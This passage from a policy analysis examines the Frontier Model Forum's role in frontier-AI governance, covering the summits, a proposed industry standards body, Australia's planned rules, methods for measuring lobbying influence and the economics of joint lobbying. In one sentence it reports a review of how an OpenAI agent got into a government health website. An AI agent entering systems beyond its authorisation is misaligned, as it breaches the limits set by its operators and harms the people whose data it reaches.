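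Voluntary standards can also prepare the way for legislation, as the Seoul commitments did for California's Senate Bill 53. Hassabis wanted something similar for his proposed standards body, with regulators adopting its tests once they had proved reliable. SAFA could still follow this path, but the companies no longer have a government partner that has agreed to adopt its tests.

### Governments in autumn 2026

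On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he asked for national and international standards. Stan reports both events as background to the plan for SAFA, but mentions no role for an industry body in the governments' statement.

Australia has been more specific. On 10 November its government announced plans for mandatory safety and security rules covering every frontier AI company operating in the country. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, companies would have to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties,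 and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

Australia's plan covers much the same work as SAFA but assigns it to public bodies. On the same day, the government published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. It called the company's disclosure of the incident inadequate. After that, it would have been surprising for the government to leave incident reporting to a body that OpenAI had helped set up.

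Australia's plan, as Piper Alderman describes it, gives an industry body no formal role. SAFA might still be useful there, for instance by developing tests or qualifying evaluators whom the regulator could accept. The government has not yet published a draft law or defined which companies and models the rules will cover.

The White House's request for industry consensus is the closest any of these governments has come to giving such a body a role, but it set a condition for future involvement and did not offer authority. Hassabis hoped that an American body would lead to shared international standards. If SAFA starts on time, it may be running before the Geneva summit in 2027, but it is unclear whether the Swiss hosts would work with it. Other governments would have good reason to hesitate over standards from a private American organisation that their own developers did not help found.

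## Collective and individual influence compared

At the summits, governments mostly dealt with AI developers individually. The companies used the Forum mainly for work among themselves. The table below compares the cases using the same four questions.

| Case | Was the Forum present? | Which channel? | Whose proposals? | Would the result have differed without the Forum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Yes, and it later became the manager | Collective | The founders' | Yes, though some grantees had other donors |
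| Bletchley Park | Yes, but not listed for the agreement on testing | Individual | Mainly the British government's | Probably not |
| Seoul | Yes | Individual | The British guide, the White House commitments and early company policies | Probably not |
| Safety frameworks | Yes, as an adviser | Individual | The Seoul text, METR and early company policies | Perhaps in some details |
| Information sharing | Yes, as organiser | Collective | The Forum's and its members' | Probably |
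| Paris | Yes, with a side event | Individual | The French government's | No sign of it |
| New Delhi | No known public role | Individual | The Indian government's and the signatories' | No sign of it |
| Planned standards body | No known role | Three companies together, outside the Forum | Hassabis's | No sign of it |

The Forum continued to have a public role in the summits after Seoul. In its annual report, it describes a side event it hosted in Paris in February 2025, called "Securing the Future of AI". Ten panellists discussed what a safety framework should contain, open questions about designing and applying one, and steps towards aligning standards internationally. The Forum thus used the deadline for the frameworks to present its work, but hosting a side event gave it no say in the official statement, which was mostly about other subjects.

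The answers in the last column are the least certain, because nobody can observe how a summit would have gone without the Forum. Political scientists face the same problem when they study other interest groups, and they have developed several ways to work around it.

### How political scientists measure influence

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Andreas Dür (2008) defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences, and compares three methods of measuring it.

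The most common method is process tracing, in which a researcher finds out what a group wanted, whom it approached, how officials responded and how much of its position appeared in the final decision. One of Dür's examples is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company heads, and the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the EU's single market. Cowles argued that the group had influence, citing its access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

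By this standard, the Forum does badly on the Seoul commitments. It had access, but it published its first advice on safety frameworks almost six months after the companies signed. It does better on the use of the word "frontier" at Bletchley, because its founders defined the term first and the British definition closely resembled theirs.

Missing evidence is the main weakness of process tracing. If a group lobbied in private, the researcher finds a gap in the chain of events and may wrongly conclude that nothing happened. The method therefore tends to underestimate influence.

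The second method is to ask the group itself, other groups or expert observers how much influence the group has. This is fairly simple, and the answers can take every kind of influence into account, but they measure what people believe. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists complain about each other's power. The Forum has a reason to exaggerate its influence, because it has to justify its fees to its members, and a reason to play it down, because it has promised not to lobby.

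The third method is to compare the outcome with what each party wanted. One version, which Schneider and Baltz applied to 15 EU proposals, measures how far a government moved towards a group's ideal position:

influence = |ideal position − government's initial position| − |ideal position − final position|

A positive result means the government moved closer to what the group wanted. This method can detect influence that left no other trace. However, it tends to overestimate influence, because a group may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to its efforts.

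### Private drafts and shared members

All three methods work poorly for the Forum, partly because governments and companies negotiated the summit texts in private. For example, the Seoul commitments provide for less outside checking than the British guide of 2023 did. A company, the Forum or one of the governments may have argued for the weaker wording, but it is impossible to tell which without the drafts.

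Interviews could fill some of these gaps, but only the negotiators know what happened, and they have reputations to protect. Comparing preferences with outcomes also requires knowing what the companies really wanted. Their published statements are a poor guide, because most appeared after the negotiations. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

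The Forum's overlap with its members is an even bigger problem. Suppose a rule's strictness can range from 0 to 10. A government starts at 8, the Forum and its six members all want 3, and the final rule is at 5. The formula gives the Forum and every member the same score, |3 − 8| − |3 − 5| = 3, even if one company did all the persuading.

Dür also describes a refinement in which the researcher compares the actors in pairs to see whose position was closer to the outcome. The Forum and its six members form 21 pairs, and in this example every pair is a tie.

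The same overlap also limits process tracing. If a member of the Forum's operating board suggests a change in a meeting with an official, even a complete record may not show whether that person was speaking for the Forum or for their employer. An official surveyed later may not remember which it was.

Dür recommends combining methods, so that one that underestimates influence can correct one that overestimates it. One combination compares a group's own view of its influence with the views of other participants and the researcher's analysis. The Forum claims a key role in pioneering safety frameworks. The participants who publicly described the drafting in Seoul credited companies and governments, and the dates of the documents support their account. This is a rough version of the method because it relies on public statements rather than interviews, but two of the three sources count against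 the Forum's claim.

A test of influence can also be too strict. Dür describes a study of the Oil Companies International Maritime Forum, which opposed a European fund to compensate victims of oil pollution. The industry achieved its aims, but the study concluded that it had little influence because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagreed, arguing that a group that achieves its aims is influential. The Frontier Model Forum also works on technical questions, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss its work, because the definition of "significant" help with a biological weapon could determine whether a company releases a model.

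Groups can also exert influence at different stages: when governments set the agenda, when they make a decision, and when someone carries it out. Most of the Forum's visible work on the Seoul commitments belongs to the last stage, so looking only at the signing would leave it out.

### Records of access

Registers of meetings and lobbying are the most concrete evidence of access, but the available totals do not separate the Forum from its members. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that 120 per cent more lobbyists worked on AI in the United States in 2023 than in 2022, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of those in Washington. They add that in Brussels in 2023, senior members of the European Commission held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

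These figures show that companies had much more access than civil society did. They do not show how much of that access the Forum had, and it existed for only the last five months of that year. They also combine its members with every other company that had an interest in AI.

A count for each organisation would be useful, but it would not give a fair comparison between the Forum and its members, because the registers omit much of what the Forum does:

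- **Britain:** Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words on the subject. The lists leave out most meetings with the officials who write the drafts. If the Forum's staff discussed a testing method with a specialist at the AI Security Institute, the meeting would probably not appear.
- **United States:** Companies and associations report their spending on lobbying and the issues it covered. According to Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, the law counts paid representatives as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for a client on lobbying. A safety researcher who briefs an agency twice a year is outside this definition. Amazon's and Microsoft's totals, on the other hand, cover everything they lobby about, including taxes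 and government contracts.
- **European Union:** Organisations declare their own lobbying costs in the transparency register, and senior Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists. As Dür points out, lists of lobbyists registered with the EU can miss influence that reaches Brussels through national governments.

If the Forum keeps its promise not to lobby, it should have little or no lobbying to report in the United States. A low count could therefore mean that it had no influence, or that officials learned from its workshops and papers instead.

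Wei and colleagues' interviewees also described private dinners, social events and panels as opportunities for companies to meet policymakers. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Even a complete register of meetings would not show who proposed a sentence in a summit text.

### What observers and news reports add

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and other non-profits, but to nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

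Interviewees identified agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They identified direct advocacy in 13, industry's influence on academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. These are perceptions of influence. The study does not discuss the Forum, but several of the answers are relevant to it.

Companies can set the agenda by establishing a standard before lawmakers have chosen one. The study's examples include the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic wrote alone, and the White House commitments, which seven companies made together. One interviewee said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus" because governments often defer to it. If that is right, the Forum's announcement of an emerging consensus on biological risks could influence governments more than dozens of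 meetings.

However, the trade associations that interviewees discussed usually lobby against regulation of general-purpose AI. They are also a channel for collective influence, and some have far more money than the Forum. TechNet, for example, spent $25 million on an advertising campaign about the benefits of AI, more than eight times the Forum's revenue in 2025. The Forum's members can use such associations for political work that the Forum has promised not to do, so the Forum's record does not show everything that AI companies achieve together.

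Other answers pointed to individual rather than collective influence. In seven interviews, interviewees mentioned the influence of social or intellectual status. One thought that elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another said that an executive's many personal relationships gave that person a greater voice. An association cannot easily offer this kind of prestige, although it can offer expertise.

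The study is small and concerns American policy. The researchers looked for regulatory capture in a broad sense, including rules that are too weak as well as rules that hold back competitors. They found widespread concern about it, though most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues classified signs of industry influence, which they call mechanisms of capture, in 100 news articles. They gathered 25 of the articles themselves and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. They identified 249 instances across the 100 articles. The Reuters articles averaged about two each around Bletchley and Seoul and about three each around Paris.

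This does not show that industry became more influential in Paris. The researchers make no causal claim, and an increase could reflect changes in reporting as well as in companies' conduct. The classification also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they chose no mechanism in common. They settled their differences by discussion.

Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40 per cent of the articles they gathered themselves but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. News reports are evidently an unreliable way to detect private influence, especially when a body works mostly through expert meetings. The Forum resembles one mechanism on their list, consortia that develop and dictate practices without other interested parties. However, it has little power to dictate the practices it develops, and outside experts take part in some of its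 work.

### When companies lobby together

In a 2012 paper in the *Journal of International Economics*, the economists Bombardini and Trebbi studied why companies in some industries lobby through an association while those in others lobby separately. Using American lobbying reports from 1999 to 2001, they matched 3,448 companies and associations to their industries. They calculated what share of each manufacturing industry's spending on trade lobbying came from individual companies.

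In the average industry, companies acting alone accounted for about two thirds of the lobbying spending. But in 40 to 55 per cent of industries, individual companies did more than 90 per cent of the lobbying, and in 15 to 20 per cent, associations did.

Competition explained part of the difference. Companies lobbied together more, and alone less, in industries where many firms shared the market and buyers could easily replace one product with another. In one comparison, the share of lobbying that companies did alone was about 4 to 6 percentage points higher in industries with the least replaceable products than in the others. This is a little surprising, since fierce competition might be expected to make cooperation harder.

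Bombardini and Trebbi explain it with a simple model of two domestic companies, each facing a foreign rival that makes the same product. A tariff on the rival lets the domestic company charge more:

price of product *i* = *c* + *T* + *tᵢ*

Here *c* is the cost of making the product, *T* is a tariff on the whole industry's products, and *tᵢ* is an extra tariff on product *i* alone. A company that lobbies by itself can obtain *tᵢ*, but when it raises its price, customers may switch to the other domestic company. A common tariff raises both prices, so fewer customers switch. But when lobbying for *T*, each company pays for a benefit it has to share, so both spend too little. When the products are similar enough, the common tariff is still the better choice.

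Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, which suggests that they would lobby alone, but many customers can replace one company's model with another's, which suggests that they would lobby together. The AI market is also changing too quickly for a study of manufacturing around 2000 to determine which is more likely.

The distinction between common and individual benefits is more useful. A government contract or permission to release a blocked model benefits one company, like *tᵢ*, while clearer antitrust guidance or a widely accepted safety test benefits the whole group, like *T*. Bombardini and Trebbi cite survey evidence suggesting that companies lobby jointly mostly for general laws. The Forum's members have behaved similarly. Anthropic negotiated alone when an export-control order froze its models, while the Forum asked Congress for clearer antitrust guidance.

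In an earlier version of the study, Bombardini and Trebbi also found that industries that lobbied more through associations had higher tariffs and other trade barriers. They could not explain why, and the correlation does not prove that associations lobby more effectively. Applying this finding to the Forum would be risky, because the Forum reports a different kind of influence and would hardly appear in data on lobbying expenses.

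### The case for the collective channel

A company cannot solve some safety problems alone, such as jailbreaks that work on several companies' models and safeguards that depend on what competitors do. Rivals need a lawful setting in which to discuss these problems, and occasional meetings between executives could hardly have produced the Forum's information-sharing agreement.

Governments also benefit from having one counterpart. An agency that wants to know how developers test for biological risks can learn a lot from one Forum workshop, while separate meetings with each company would take longer and might produce incompatible answers. A joint technical finding is also more credible than one company's claim because competitors have had a chance to object. This matters most to small agencies without specialists in every field.

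These advantages depend on the Forum's ability to speak for its members, which governments have rarely relied on it to do. A government that needs to involve the whole industry also has to contact developers outside the Forum.

Technical credibility can also give companies too much power. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know much more than their opponents. A British policy expert said such discussions can exclude groups with a stake in the political question. Even an accurate paper on thresholds may therefore leave out the people who would bear the risk.

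### The case for the individual channel

Governments at the summits wanted things that only companies could offer, such as unreleased models, binding signatures and investment. Chief executives could also decide on the spot, while the Forum's staff would have had to consult the members.

Separate promises also make it easier to see who is responsible. A joint safety policy before Bletchley would have hidden the large differences between the companies. It might have been weaker than Anthropic's, since a company acting alone can adopt a stricter rule without waiting for its competitors.

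Mistral and xAI, which were not Forum members, made the same promises at Bletchley and Seoul as the members did, which supports this view. An endorsement from the Forum seems unlikely to have added much.

However, individual acts are easier to observe than collective ones. A signature shows who made a promise, but not where the wording came from or who persuaded the company to accept it. Separate dealings between companies and governments also left some practical problems unsolved, such as the terms of early access after Bletchley. Governments' preference for these dealings shows that they found them useful, but not that they got the best result.

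### The case that governments set the terms

A third view is that governments decided what they wanted and the companies used whichever channel could deliver it, so the two channels were not really in competition. Mark Fagan, the Harvard lecturer whom Confino interviewed at the Forum's launch, similarly thought that companies and regulators depended on each other more than either would like to admit.

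The summits provide good evidence that the companies did not control the agenda. Britain chose the topics of the company policies before Bletchley, and the pledges in New Delhi followed the Indian government's interests. An agenda controlled by the companies would probably have been more consistent from one summit to the next.

The view also explains most of the table. Governments asked companies for promises because companies could keep them, and the Forum worked on the technical questions the promises left open. The Forum also ran the exchange of warnings because this required competitors to cooperate.

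But others influence what governments put on their agendas. Political scientists sometimes call control over what reaches the agenda the "second face" of power, and the Forum's founders may have exercised some of it when they helped popularise the word "frontier". Birhane and colleagues found that news articles in which governments adopted industry's framing often also contained arguments about competitiveness. Companies may have influenced the French and Indian agendas without asking, since governments sometimes adapt their policies to business because they want its investment, as Dür explains.

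"Division of labour" also makes the arrangement sound more deliberate than it was. Nobody assigned the Forum to explain how to write a safety framework, and its first brief came late. Nobody seems to have taken responsibility for standard terms of access to unreleased models either. The third view describes the results well but overstates how much governments planned them.

### When members disagree

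The Forum may also be limited to saying only what all its members accept. Its annual report does not give a voting rule for the operating board. The members may require unanimity, or they may simply avoid outvoting one another. Even without a formal veto, a member could threaten to leave and stop paying fees.

AI developers took different positions on California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue over severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September.

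The Frontier Model Forum published its progress update that same August. The update described the Forum's new work on safety frameworks, which were closely related to the plans the bill required, but did not mention the bill. If the Forum could speak only when its members agreed, that would explain the omission. So would its promise not to lobby, which would have applied even if all six members had taken the same side.

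The Forum's later conduct makes disagreement a more plausible part of the explanation. Its director made recommendations to Congress in 2026, so the promise does not rule out taking positions on policy. The Forum seems willing to take them when it suits its members, although general recommendations are less contentious than taking a side on a particular bill.

The limit is less strict on technical subjects. The Forum has published its members' differing thresholds side by side, and it described its advice on reporting biological tests as "preliminary thinking" across its member firms. It can report disagreements but rarely settles them. For example, its biological threshold lacks a baseline.

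This makes the Forum less useful to a government that needs a definite answer. However, agreement among such different companies is valuable. If Meta, which has released powerful models openly, accepts the same threshold as Anthropic, neither can easily tell a regulator that the threshold is impractical.

The most serious disagreement so far was over the standards body planned in 2026, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pursued without Meta and outside the Forum.
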